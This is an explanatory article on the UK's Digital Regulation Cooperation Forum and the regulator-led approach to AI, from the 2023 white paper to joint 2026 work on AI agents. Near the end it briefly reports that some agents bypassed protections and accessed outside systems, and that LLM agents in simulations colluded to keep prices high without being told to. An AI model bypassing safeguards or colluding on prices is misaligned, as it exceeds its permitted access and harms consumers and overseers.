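# The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in the UK's regulator-led approach to AI

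## The forum and the 2023 white paper

Four UK regulators use the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body, to keep their work on digital services consistent: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The UK has no general AI law and no AI regulator. In a March 2023 white paper, a policy statement with no legal force, ministers left AI to existing regulators, each within its own field. Companies that build or use AI often work in several of those fields, so the approach depends on regulators interpreting the same principles in compatible ways, and the DRCF is one of the main places where they try to do this.

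### Four regulators and a forum without powers

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up the forum on 1 July 2020, and Ofcom announced it the same day in *UK regulators join forces to ensure online services work well for consumers* (2020). The three regulators wanted to keep their approaches to the same companies coherent. Their concern was online platforms rather than AI, and the DRCF's short launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, reflects this. At the time, ministers were minded to make Ofcom the regulator of online harms, the ICO had a new code on children's data before Parliament, and the CMA was leading a taskforce on competition in digital markets. The FCA, at first an observer, became a full member in April 2021.

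Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, a trade-press guide to the forum, describes what each member can enforce:

- The CMA enforces competition and consumer law, and since January 2025 it has run a special regime for digital firms with "strategic market status".
- The FCA supervises financial services, including payments, loans and investments that firms sell online.
- The ICO enforces the UK General Data Protection Regulation and the rules on cookies and tracking.
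- Ofcom regulates broadcasting and telecoms and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, search engines and services where users post content.

(The ICO, once the Information Commissioner's Office, became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. Its functions did not change.)

Rijo uses a single web page to illustrate how the regulators' responsibilities overlap. A banner on a news site that asks visitors to accept tracking is a matter for the ICO. If a dominant platform designs its own banner to steer people's data towards itself and away from rivals, it also concerns the CMA. Paid scam advertisements on the page would concern Ofcom, and also the FCA if they promoted unregulated investments.

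The forum has none of these powers. Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), it is neither a statutory nor an incorporated body, so it has no legal personality, and it gives its members no formal advice or direction. The members' chief executives must agree unanimously on strategy, the workplan, the budget and any new member, but even a unanimous decision cannot compel a regulator to do anything. Any member can leave by giving notice of three months or until the end of the current workplan, whichever is longer. In practice, each regulator can veto what the forum takes on but cannot stop the other three from using their own powers.

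The forum has a light administrative structure. The chief executives of the four member regulators meet quarterly and elect one of themselves as chair for a year. By the end of each April, they publish a workplan and a report on the previous year. The members split the costs equally. A separate DRCF chief executive runs a core team, which Rijo, citing the Institute for Government, a think tank, puts at around 20 full-time staff. Gill Whitehead, formerly of Google, Channel 4 and the BBC, became chief executive in November 2021, according to Ofcom's *Gill Whitehead appointed Chief Executive of Digital Regulators Forum* (2021). The present chief executive is Kate Jones, a specialist in technology governance, whose appointment the DRCF announced in *Kate Jones appointed new head of Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (2023). The DRCF (2026) published its sixth workplan in April 2026, when the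 CMA's Sarah Cardell was chair or about to become chair.

In December 2021, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended giving the forum a statutory footing, an independent chair and a power to resolve conflicts between members. As Rijo recounts, the government refused in March 2022, arguing that a body able to direct regulators might blur their independence and accountability. A year later, ministers had to decide who would keep regulators consistent on AI.

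### Principles without a statute

The UK government proposed its approach in a policy paper in July 2022, with only limited coordination between regulators. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded. Most supported relying on existing regulators, but many wanted more central coordination than ministers had offered, and some described expensive confusion when no regulator was clearly responsible for an issue. The white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out the revised approach.

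The white paper's starting point is that the government would regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It gives no strict legal definition of AI, but describes it by two traits that cause trouble for regulators: adaptivity, since trained systems draw inferences that their programmers may not have foreseen, and autonomy, since some systems act without a person's ongoing control. Regulation would then depend on context, so a chatbot that handles customer queries for a clothing retailer would not need the same treatment as a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

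The government used this point to argue against a new regulator. If risk depends on context, the bodies that know each context are best placed to judge it, and an AI regulator covering all sectors "would introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with them. The argument is stronger for an AI system with one obvious use, such as a credit-scoring tool, than for a model that thousands of firms adapt to different purposes. The government partly conceded this when it wrote that large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write prose and software, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. But it thought specific action on them was premature.

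In place of new rules, existing regulators would apply five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably and securely, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
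- **Fairness:** systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** there should be effective oversight and a clear line of responsibility for a system throughout its life.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

Each regulator was to interpret the principles for its own field, publish guidance and, where remits overlapped, write joint guidance with other regulators. The principles did not give the public new legal rights or widen regulators' remits, and at first regulators had no duty to follow them. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles.

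After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", ministers expected to legislate for a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken each principle into account, but it could still have concluded that its sector needed no action. The government would drop the duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. The duty would have applied to the CMA, the ICO and the other regulators separately, without requiring them to agree with each other.

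### The central functions

The UK government intended consistency to come from what it called central functions, a set of tasks that someone had to perform across all regulators. The table lists each function and the regulators' part in it.

| Central function | Work at the centre | Regulators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and evaluation | Measure whether the whole framework is working and advise ministers on changes | Evaluate their own work and contribute data |
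| Coherent implementation | Write guidance for regulators; find conflicting interpretations and gaps in powers or skills | Apply the principles and help resolve serious discrepancies |
| Risk assessment | Keep an economy-wide register of AI risks and find those that nobody covers | Help design the risk framework |
| Support for innovators | Commission or run test schemes that help firms through several sets of rules | Lend expertise |
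| Education and awareness | Guide businesses, consumers and the public | Run awareness campaigns |
| Horizon scanning | Track trends in AI with industry and researchers | Continue their own scanning |
| International interoperability | Compare UK principles with foreign rules and technical standards | No specific task |

The government was initially responsible for all seven, working "in partnership with regulators" and other bodies. It would draw on work that others were already doing, assess how effective that work was, and build capacity in-house where no one was doing it. It promised to review later whether an independent body would do the job better.

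The case for central delivery is that some AI risks do not clearly fall within any one regulator's remit. A regulator looking only at its own field may miss them, or assume that another regulator is dealing with them. Someone therefore has to look for risks across the whole economy, and the government included even unlikely catastrophes, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. By the same reasoning, four digital regulators meeting together would see more of these risks than one would alone, but they would still not cover health, employment, energy or transport.

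The white paper set out a fast timetable. Within six months, the government would issue the principles with initial guidance and publish a roadmap for the central functions. It would then agree partnerships with other organisations to deliver the first of these functions. After a year or more, it would produce a first version of all seven functions, a draft risk register and an evaluation report.

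### The forum's place in the plan

In a short passage on the DRCF, the UK government praised the forum as a "ground-breaking" coordination initiative with a valuable role in aligning regulators, but added that it "was not created to support the delivery of all the functions" on the list, or to implement the AI framework. The word "all" leaves room for the forum to help with some of the functions. However, the white paper assigns it no function of its own, and the next paragraph gives the responsibility to government.

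Elsewhere, the white paper presents the forum as a foundation for others to build on. It cites the forum's joint horizon scanning, its discussion papers on the harms and auditing of algorithms, and a pilot of a joint advice service for digital firms. The government said that existing forums might need additions or changes, and committed to finding out whether they could expand to include every regulator with a stake in AI. Many regulators lacked technical skills, so the government considered a common pool of experts and more support for bodies such as the DRCF, but did not choose between them.

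Respondents to the 2022 paper disagreed about whether the DRCF was well placed to coordinate regulators on AI, and some felt it would need more capacity. Suggested alternatives included a new "Centre for AI Governance" and appointing one existing regulator to lead the rest.

Two of the white paper's own examples illustrate the membership problem. In one, a fictional insurer has delayed an AI product because it cannot tell which rules apply. The remedy is joint guidance from the ICO, the FCA and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law. In the other, a fictional recruitment firm's software shortlists job applicants, and the guidance would come from the ICO, the Commission and the inspectorate for employment agencies. In both cases, at least one of the regulators needed to write the guidance is not a DRCF member. The forum's terms allow a new member only if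 it is an independent public body whose statutory powers over digital services overlap significantly with those of the existing four, and only if all four agree.

### The Secretary of State's letter

Shortly before the white paper appeared, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote more warmly about what the forum might do. Her letter to the members' chief executives, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (Donelan, 2023), is dated 17 March 2023. The department released it on 29 March under the heading *A pro-innovation approach to regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Donelan expected the DRCF to have "a significant role" in developing and implementing the framework, and named three areas.

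To work together on the principles, regulators would need to share knowledge, especially with those still new to AI, and Donelan considered the DRCF particularly well placed to help. She asked whether the forum could expand its activities to support cooperation, research and the transfer of knowledge on AI across the wider community of regulators. This was the most demanding of the requests, because the forum's four members would have been paying for a body that served dozens of regulators.

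Donelan wanted to explore using the forum's horizon-scanning programme to inform the central assessment of emerging risks and opportunities, and gave large language models as an example. As in the white paper, the DRCF would supply evidence and central government would make the assessment.

The government planned a multi-regulator sandbox for AI. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm develops or tests a new product with a regulator's help. The FCA already ran one, which, according to the government, had worked with over 800 businesses and brought them to market an estimated 40% faster on average. Sir Patrick Vallance had recommended the multi-regulator AI version in a review of regulation for the government. Donelan wanted to learn from the DRCF members' experience and hoped to "collaborate directly with the DRCF" in setting it up. The government used the term "sandbox" loosely,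 since for the time being it preferred to offer firms tailored advice rather than a test environment with relaxed rules. It also planned to begin with one sector and several regulators, whereas the DRCF was piloting a version that crossed sectors.

Donelan made further work "subject to your agreement" rather than instructing the regulators to do it. She proposed that officials and the regulators' teams spend the next few months developing recommendations, which would feed into an implementation plan later in 2023. She offered no money or staff in the letter. Two of the recipients were also waiting for major new powers under the bills that became the Online Safety Act and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Neither bill had passed yet, and Donelan listed both among the department's tasks.

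### The forum's reply

The regulators responded jointly in the DRCF's *Response to the Government's White Paper*, a four-page submission to the consultation that ran until 21 June 2023. They welcomed the government's recognition that regulators had to coordinate closely as they considered the principles, built technical knowledge and looked for issues that cut across their remits. They also made supporting AI governance a priority for the year, which they planned to do "by building consensus" on how to apply the principles.

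The four regulators' firmest commitments were about their own work. They would consider jointly how the principles applied within their remits, and had begun with fairness. Each would explain how it defined and promoted fairness in decisions made by algorithms, so that they could map the differences. Fairness is a sensible place to start because fair processing of personal data, fair treatment of a borrower and a fair market are separate legal concepts, and a single AI system can breach all three at once. The regulators would also develop their staff's skills and examine the uses and risks of generative AI, which produces content such as text or images.

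The DRCF gave a cautious yes to Donelan's question about other regulators. It was "open to discussions" on how it might help them understand and manage AI, and might invite them to workshops on the principles or on generative AI. It also pointed to existing ways of sharing knowledge. Ten other UK regulators attended its quarterly roundtables, and 27 took part in a working group on AI that the ICO had hosted since 2019. It did not propose to admit new members or take responsibility for how other regulators applied the principles.

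They were even more reserved about the central functions. They noted the proposal and the government's intention to use existing expertise rather than duplicate it, and said that they "would be happy to share insights". They did not volunteer to run any of the functions, ask for powers or funding, or take a position on the due-regard duty, the part of the plan that would have changed their legal obligations. Perhaps some of that silence was tact, since each member could respond separately, as the CMA did.

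The regulators also left the sandbox to the government. They were using a government grant, which ran to the end of August 2023, to research how a joint advice service might let a firm put one question to several regulators. They expected the findings to be useful to whoever designed the sandbox. The research led to the DRCF's own AI and Digital Hub, which offered informal advice but not product testing.

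## The 2024 government response and the regulators' AI strategies

In February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) responded to the 409 written submissions on the white paper. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) kept the basic design, in which existing regulators would continue to apply the five principles without a new legal duty to do so. DSIT also asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. All four DRCF members did, and their plans give some idea of how similarly they understood the principles.

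### A duty deferred and a request for plans

Most respondents had supported the proposed duty of "due regard", though nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources and skills to carry it out. About a third wanted further legal measures, such as wider powers of investigation. Others feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation, and preferred to see the voluntary version in operation first. DSIT sided with them, arguing that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" while the framework was still taking shape. DSIT wrote that it still expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, but in the next paragraph it promised only to evaluate whether the duty was necessary.

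The evidence for that decision would come from the regulators' own plans and a review of gaps in their powers. The plans were weak evidence, since a regulator writing publicly for ministers has some reason to present its existing powers as adequate. The gap review seemed likely to be more thorough, because DSIT intended to involve other government departments.

DSIT also announced £10 million to help regulators build AI skills and tools, after finding that some were much less prepared than others. It had not yet decided how to divide the money. An even split between the 14 bodies it asked for plans would have given each about £700,000.

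Ministers asked each regulator to cover four subjects: what it was doing about the white paper, which AI risks it saw in its sector, how its skills compared with its needs, and what it planned for the next 12 months. In a letter to Ofcom, DSIT explained that businesses wanted to prepare for how regulators would interpret the principles and civil society groups wanted to look for gaps. In *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, Donelan and Badenoch let the CMA decide the form and substance of its answer. That freedom suited independent regulators but made their answers harder to compare.

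Ten of the 14 bodies were not DRCF members:

- the Bank of England
- the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC)
- the Health and Safety Executive
- the Legal Services Board
- the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency
- the Office for Nuclear Regulation
- the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of the Department for Business and Trade
- Ofgem, the energy regulator
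- Ofqual, which regulates exams and qualifications in England
- Ofsted, which inspects schools and children's services in England.

The government later published the answers together, according to Wiggin's *Regulators publish updates on strategic approaches to AI*, a law firm's summary.

### The central function and the forum

DSIT had begun building the white paper's central functions inside the department. It had recruited specialists in risk, data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor AI risks across sectors. It planned to consult in 2024 on an economy-wide risk register, which it wanted to be "a single source of truth" for regulators and departments. It also published its first guidance for regulators on applying the principles.

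DSIT also planned to set up a steering committee within government by spring 2024, made up of officials and "key regulators", to guide coordination between regulators. One purpose of the new structure was to stop regulators from issuing overlapping or contradictory guidance. The DRCF had been doing much the same job for its four members since 2020, but DSIT did not propose to build the new structure around it. DSIT said it would continue to work with the DRCF, and it was funding the forum's pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub.

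DSIT had far more people than the forum's small core team. Its AI staff grew from around 20 in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of that year, including staff at the new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

Ofcom (2024) reported that it had talked to the government, partly through the DRCF, about how regulators might work with the department's Central AI Risk Function. The steering committee may have met, but Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA did not mention it in the strategies they published that spring, and Ofcom did not include it in its 2026 account of its work with government.

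### The case for binding duties on model developers

DSIT accepted that regulating AI by context works poorly for "highly capable general-purpose AI", meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced systems of the day. If a hospital and a recruiter use the same model and its outputs are biased, both could discriminate, and no single regulator would be responsible for the model itself. DSIT added that many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train such models. The law more often applies to the organisation using the system, which may be unable to find or correct the fault.

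A fictional case in the response shows how this might happen. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that a British software company built on a foreign developer's model. The developer trained the model on biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified candidate. When the candidate brings a discrimination claim, the accountancy firm will commonly be liable and, in limited circumstances, so will the software company. Holding the developer liable is much harder, although the developer is probably best placed to fix the model.

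DSIT relied on voluntary measures for the time being. Seven leading AI companies had published their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and some had agreed to let governments test new models. But DSIT doubted that voluntary measures would be enough in the long run. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable models, so their commercial incentives might not match the public interest, and voluntary agreements would become harder to manage as more developers appeared. DSIT expected every country to want some mandatory rules eventually.

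DSIT proposed to aim these rules at the few companies developing the most powerful models. It would identify them by combining the amount of computing used in training with tests of what a model could do, and would revise the thresholds as the technology changed. The companies might then have duties on risk management, corporate governance and openness about training data. DSIT argued that it should wait because premature rules could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. It would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers were falling short and it was confident that new rules would reduce risk without unduly harming innovation and competition.

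Such duties would have operated alongside the regulator-led system because they would have applied to a model before anyone had chosen a use for it. DSIT left open who would enforce them, but noted that the ICO and the CMA could already act against developers over personal data, competition and consumer protection.

### Four strategies compared

Ofcom published its strategy first, on 26 March 2024. The FCA's *AI Update* followed in April, and the CMA (2024) published its strategy on 29 April. The ICO published on the day of the deadline (Sidley, *ICO Publishes Its Strategic Approach to Regulating AI*). The table compares the four strategies and includes one later entry for the ICO.

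| | CMA | FCA | ICO | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal powers** | Competition law, merger control, market investigations and consumer law | Principles for Businesses, the Consumer Duty, and rules on governance and resilience | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Online Safety Act, telecoms rules, Broadcasting Code, and competition and consumer powers shared with the CMA |
| **Use of the five principles** | Adds six principles of its own | Matches all five to existing rules | Discusses each in relation to data protection law | Links them to online safety outcomes and to its work on AI risks |
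| **Priorities** | Large technology firms' control of AI inputs and routes to customers; partnerships; cloud services | Learning how financial firms use AI; resilience; safe testing | AI in biometrics; children's privacy; online tracking | Synthetic media; personalisation; security and resilience |
| **Gaps admitted** | Some harmful partnerships may fall outside merger rules | No rules specifically on the transparency or explainability of AI | In 2026: current training practices make compliance technically difficult | Says only that it "may" have powers over personalised pricing |
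| **Work through the DRCF** | Research on consumers and generative AI; auditing and governance | The same consumer research; research on deepfakes | Joint research; sharing approaches to AI audits | Fairness in algorithmic decisions; the market for algorithm auditors; horizon scanning |

All four DRCF regulators also planned to help run the AI and Digital Hub. Stephenson Harwood's *AI update* describes the ICO's priorities, and Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO explains its strategic approach to AI* covers its DRCF work. Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI* describes how the ICO addressed each of the white paper's principles in turn.

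The FCA gave the most detailed mapping. On accountability, it explained that banks, insurers and its larger solo-regulated firms must make a senior manager responsible for each area of the business, including any AI used there. The FCA and the Bank of England had asked whether firms should appoint a senior manager specifically for AI, and respondents thought the existing arrangements were sufficient. On redress, customers can complain to the firm about an AI decision and then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The mapping is thinner on explainability, where the FCA could point only to firms' general duties to communicate clearly and deal openly with customers.

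The CMA instead published six principles for foundation models, which are large models that companies can adapt to many tasks: access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. Only the last two closely match the government's list. The others reflect the CMA's main concern, that a few large technology firms would control the computing power and data that rivals need, or the search engines and phones through which customers reach AI services. The CMA also warned that burdensome AI rules could protect these firms, because smaller competitors might be unable to afford compliance. DSIT's plan to limit binding duties to the developers of the most powerful models would have eased this problem, but not removed it for a new company trying to build such a model.

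Ofcom organised its strategy around risks that arise in more than one of the sectors it regulates. Synthetic media, meaning content wholly or partly generated by AI, can appear in a television programme, a social media post or a scam call. Ofcom can act on all three, but under separate laws. It can enforce the Broadcasting Code against a broadcaster, require an online service to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and instruct a telecoms company to block numbers used for fraud.

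The regulators answered DSIT's question about skills mostly by describing their existing staff. Ofcom reported over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI. The CMA had more than 80 people in its data and technology unit, and the FCA had recruited over 75 data scientists. None of the three estimated how many AI specialists it would need, so DSIT did not get the comparison it had requested.

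### What fairness means to each regulator

The white paper's fairness principle allows organisations to choose a description of fairness that suits the system and the relevant law, so the government intended some variation between regulators.

The FCA judges fairness mainly by what happens to customers. Under its Consumer Duty, financial firms must act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and help retail customers pursue their financial goals. A firm whose AI amplifies bias and gives some groups worse results might breach the good faith requirement, unless it can objectively justify the difference. The FCA also expects vulnerable customers to do as well as others, and it recognises that more precise AI risk assessments could price some people out of a market.

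The FCA summarised the ICO's guidance as requiring that the processing of personal data be fair and not lead to unfair outcomes. The law in force in 2024 also gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. Where an exception applied, they had to be able to contest the decision.

For the CMA, "fair dealing" means that firms compete without favouring their own products, forcing customers to buy two products together, or otherwise abusing their position. Its consumer work brings it closer to the FCA. The CMA considers personalised prices harmful if they unfairly target vulnerable people or spread costs unfairly across society.

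Ofcom uses "fairness" in several ways. In online safety, it links fairness to users' ability to control what they see and who can contact them. The Broadcasting Code has its own fairness rules, which apply to broadcasters' use of synthetic media. In telecoms, Ofcom is concerned that AI could be used to charge people different prices based on their personal characteristics, and it wants customers to have enough information to compare offers.

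A hypothetical phone company can bring all four meanings together. Suppose it uses AI to set a different price for each customer, and sells the handset on credit:

- The ICO would ask whether the company had used customers' data fairly and told them about the profiling.
- The FCA would ask whether the credit gave some groups worse results without good reason.
- Ofcom would ask whether customers could understand and compare the prices.
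- The CMA would ask whether the company was using the prices to keep out rivals.

The regulators would agree on much of this. All of them would be concerned about a hidden price rise aimed at vulnerable customers, for example. But they could disagree about a discount that the company offered only to customers it identified as most likely to leave. Those customers would benefit, though the CMA gives this kind of offer as an example of how an established firm could exclude new competitors.

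The regulators' demands could also conflict when a firm tests for bias. To show the FCA that its AI treats ethnic groups fairly, a lender may need data on customers' ethnicity. Data protection law gives this data special protection, so the lender would have to meet stricter conditions before using it. The two regulators' aims are compatible, but a firm would need advice that covers both sets of rules.

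Two arrangements outside the DRCF also matter for fairness. The CMA and the ICO were working on a joint statement about foundation models. The FCA pointed out that the EHRC is responsible for the Equality Act's ban on discrimination in Great Britain. Even if the DRCF's four members agreed on an account of fairness, they would still need the EHRC to settle what counts as unlawful discrimination.

### What changed by 2026

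The bill that the CMA was waiting for in 2024 is now law, and its special regime for digital firms is in force. The CMA's 2024 strategy listed mobile systems, search and workplace software as possible areas for investigation, because people reach many AI services through them. The law also allows the CMA to test the algorithms of firms it designates.

Ofcom's approach has changed more visibly. Ofcom (2026) published its 2026/27 strategy on 4 June 2026, in response to a government request that regulators show how they support economic growth. It organised the strategy around its own regulatory principles, starting with "a bias against intervention" and a willingness to act promptly when necessary, whereas in 2024 it had used the white paper's five principles as a "useful lens" for its work. Companies in its sectors can deploy AI without seeking its approval if they are confident they can do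 so responsibly.

Ofcom has nevertheless been willing to use its powers. It was the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X. After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that raised widespread fears about cyberattacks, Ofcom worked with the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and another government body to update companies on the risks. Ofcom is also studying whether telecoms customers, especially those who are vulnerable or uncomfortable using AI, need new protections as companies adopt it.

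Parliament is adding to Ofcom's responsibilities one subject at a time. Ofcom expects to gain new powers to protect users through regulations that will follow two recent Acts, one on crime and policing and one on schools and children's wellbeing. When it published the strategy, it was also preparing for duties on data centres under a cybersecurity bill then before Parliament. These additions extend the regulator-led approach without a general AI law and may create new overlaps with other regulators.

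The ICO has tested how far it can use existing law to regulate the companies that develop AI models. On 8 October 2026, it announced the results of its work with ten of the largest developers operating in the UK. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All ten had made or promised changes, including clearer information about how they use personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO is checking whether the companies keep their promises.

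The ICO obtained changes from American, Canadian and Chinese companies without a new AI law, which is evidence that a regulator with an ordinary remit can influence foreign model developers. But its powers concern personal data, so they do not cover many of the dangers DSIT had in mind in 2024, such as a model that helps someone design a weapon. Companies had also promised some of the changes but not yet made them when the ICO announced the results.

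The ICO also acknowledged that the way companies currently train foundation models makes it technically challenging to comply with data protection law, and it is raising these limits of the law with the government. It set out its position on whether a model may contain personal data and on how developers can lawfully use sensitive data. In *Mind the gap*, a legal analysis of the ICO's expectations, Jameson finds that they broadly match EU guidance but differ on documentation and sensitive data. A developer serving both markets therefore cannot assume that meeting one set of expectations will satisfy the other.

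The ICO has since turned to AI agents, which can use tools and websites to complete tasks with little human oversight. Its technology director, Richard Nevinson, warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and accessed outside systems. It opened a six-week call for evidence on agents the same day it announced the developers' changes. DIGIT reports that the ICO will use the responses in new guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

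## What the forum has done on AI since 2024

Since 2024, the DRCF's work on AI has moved from advising individual firms to publishing joint positions on AI agents. It began with the AI and Digital Hub, the pilot advice service that DSIT funded.

### The AI and Digital Hub and the 2025/26 workplan

Through the Hub, an innovator could get a single informal answer from all four regulators, but a firm that needed a licence still had to apply to the regulator concerned. The pilot finished in February 2025, according to the DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025). Two months later, the forum was still completing its evaluation and planned to publish the final case studies so that firms that had never used the Hub could learn from the answers. The DRCF (2026) later wrote that the pilot had "demonstrated the value" of informal collaboration between regulators, but this is the forum's assessment of its own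 service. It would be more informative to measure whether the firms it advised launched products sooner or made fewer legal mistakes.

To prepare the 2025/26 workplan, the DRCF asked for suggestions in October 2024. It received 47 responses, about half from industry and most of the rest from civil society and academia. Respondents wanted the regulators to apply their rules to AI consistently and to work with a wider group of regulators. The four members agreed to:

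- set up groups to share knowledge about deepfakes, AI agents and ways of checking AI systems, and publish periodic updates
- work out how each member's rules might apply to AI, and "identify and resolve any points of conflict"
- share what they learned about auditing AI systems
- hold a roundtable at which the ICO and FCA would hear from financial firms about uncertainty in the rules.

The promise to resolve conflicts comes closest to the consistency that ministers wanted in 2023, but it depends on agreement between the regulators involved. The workplan also does not commit members to finishing everything it lists. The previous year's plan included an update to a 2021 joint statement by the CMA and ICO, which is relevant to online advertising, but the regulators dropped the update when the timetable for data protection legislation changed.

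Pairs of members have done some of the more specific work on AI. In March 2025, the CMA and ICO followed their earlier work on foundation models with a publication on open and closed access to these models, which explains how data protection, competition and consumer law interact. The ICO also planned to work with the FCA's AI Lab, which supports financial firms developing AI, to encourage those firms to build data protection into their products from the start.

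### The Thematic Innovation Hub

In October 2025, the DRCF launched the Thematic Innovation Hub, with AI agents as its first theme. The DRCF chose a technology and asked many firms about it, whereas the pilot had started with one firm's question. The forum ran a call for views, a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, in London and Edinburgh.

The call for views closed on 6 November 2025. UK Finance (2025), a trade body for 300 financial firms, submitted the combined views of members in retail banking, payments and financial technology. Because the forum has no legal personality, its *Call for Views* told respondents to treat their answers as submissions to each of the four regulators. A company that described a compliance problem in its response was therefore disclosing it to all four, each of which has enforcement powers.

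The DRCF published eight lessons from the series on 10 April 2026. Several were practical:

- **Speed:** agents act faster than firms can review what they do, so firms could release new capabilities in stages and monitor them in real time.
- **Permission:** an agent's authority could expire when it finishes the task. An agent looking for a mortgage, for example, would stop once the user had secured one.
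- **Proportion:** regulators should set duties according to how much autonomy a system has and where a firm uses it, rather than attach a single "agentic" label.
- **Liability:** when several companies' agents work together, there should be tiers of responsibility and a clearly identified party that answers for the result.

Firms also asked for common standards across the regulators. The DRCF published favourable comments from three participants: Salesforce, Skyscanner and a start-up called compostable.ai. Its co-founder, Mohamed Zamzam, qualified his praise by saying that the UK had to move "from dialogue to coherent, interoperable standards at pace". The comments are evidence that some firms valued the meetings, but the hub could not write the standards firms wanted.

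### The foresight paper on AI agents

The forum's horizon-scanning team studied agents in parallel and published *The Future of Agentic AI* on 31 March 2026. The team began with four possible futures, based on earlier work by the ICO. They varied in how capable agents became and how widely people used them, from "scarce simple agents" to "ubiquitous agents". Experts from the four regulators then looked for points in each future where their rules could support each other or conflict. The team combined their findings with desk research and the responses to the call for views.

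The regulators set out five levels of autonomy for AI systems:

1. A **tool** does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document.
2. An **assistant** plans a few steps and suggests what to do next, but leaves the user to act.
3. An **operator** completes a limited task, such as submitting an expense claim, once the user has authorised it.
4. A **collaborator** starts and coordinates longer work, and asks for approval of important decisions.
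5. An **autonomous actor** makes decisions and manages resources with little human help.

In March 2026, the regulators placed most practical uses at the assistant or operator level and considered the top two levels largely theoretical. By November, the FCA was talking to companies that planned to offer personal AI agents to UK consumers, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026).

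Some of the risks the DRCF identified arise because agents combine decisions. An agent can gather a user's data, choose a product, accept the terms and pay within moments, so the user may never consider each step separately. Users may also stop comparing products themselves. Companies would then compete to be chosen by the agent, which may not mean offering the best product or price.

The regulators also considered collusion. In experiments, agents based on large language models repeatedly settled on prices above the competitive level and kept them there without being told to. The experiments were simulations, so they do not show how often agents would collude in real markets. But the possibility poses a problem for regulators, because a network of agents could cause harm even if each agent seems harmless.

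All four regulators agreed that existing law covers AI agents and that a company remains responsible for compliance when its agent acts autonomously. They were less certain how to divide responsibility when many companies' systems interact, since an error in one agent can spread to others and become hard to trace. Some respondents also saw a tension between legal requirements for human control and the automation that makes agents useful. The regulators suggested requiring an agent to ask permission at certain points, such as before it gives payment details, but users who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

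The document has little legal weight. The DRCF stated on the second page that readers should not take it as a sign of any member's current or future policy, and the forum did not try to agree a common definition of agentic AI. The document is useful mainly because it puts the four regulators' duties side by side.

### Worked example: an agent that buys car insurance

The DRCF illustrated these duties with a retailer's customer assistant. A personal agent that buys a financial product raises harder questions, because it acts for the consumer and deals with several companies. Suppose a user asks a technology company's agent to find and buy cheaper car insurance. The agent reads her emails and bank records, searches several insurers' websites, chooses a policy, accepts the terms and pays.

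The ICO's rules apply as soon as the agent uses her personal data. The company may use only the data the task requires, so it could struggle to justify giving the agent access to her whole inbox. It must also tell her how it uses her information. One company may supply the underlying model, another the software that directs it, and others the tools and data. SCL's legal commentary *When AI Acts* explains that this makes it harder to establish which company is the "controller", the organisation with the main legal responsibility for the data. If an insurer's system then refuses her cover automatically, the insurer may need to involve a person in the decision.

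Ofcom's role depends on how the agent searches. Under the Online Safety Act, a service that searches more than one website or database may count as a search service. The technology company would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, such as a fake insurer's website. The DRCF cautioned that whether an agent falls under the Act depends on the facts of the case.

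The FCA would ask whether the technology company needs authorisation. Stan explains that the company has to consider this once its agent goes beyond giving information and starts to act, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, intermediation and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. An agent that recommends a policy and pays for it could do several of these at once. The company cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider.

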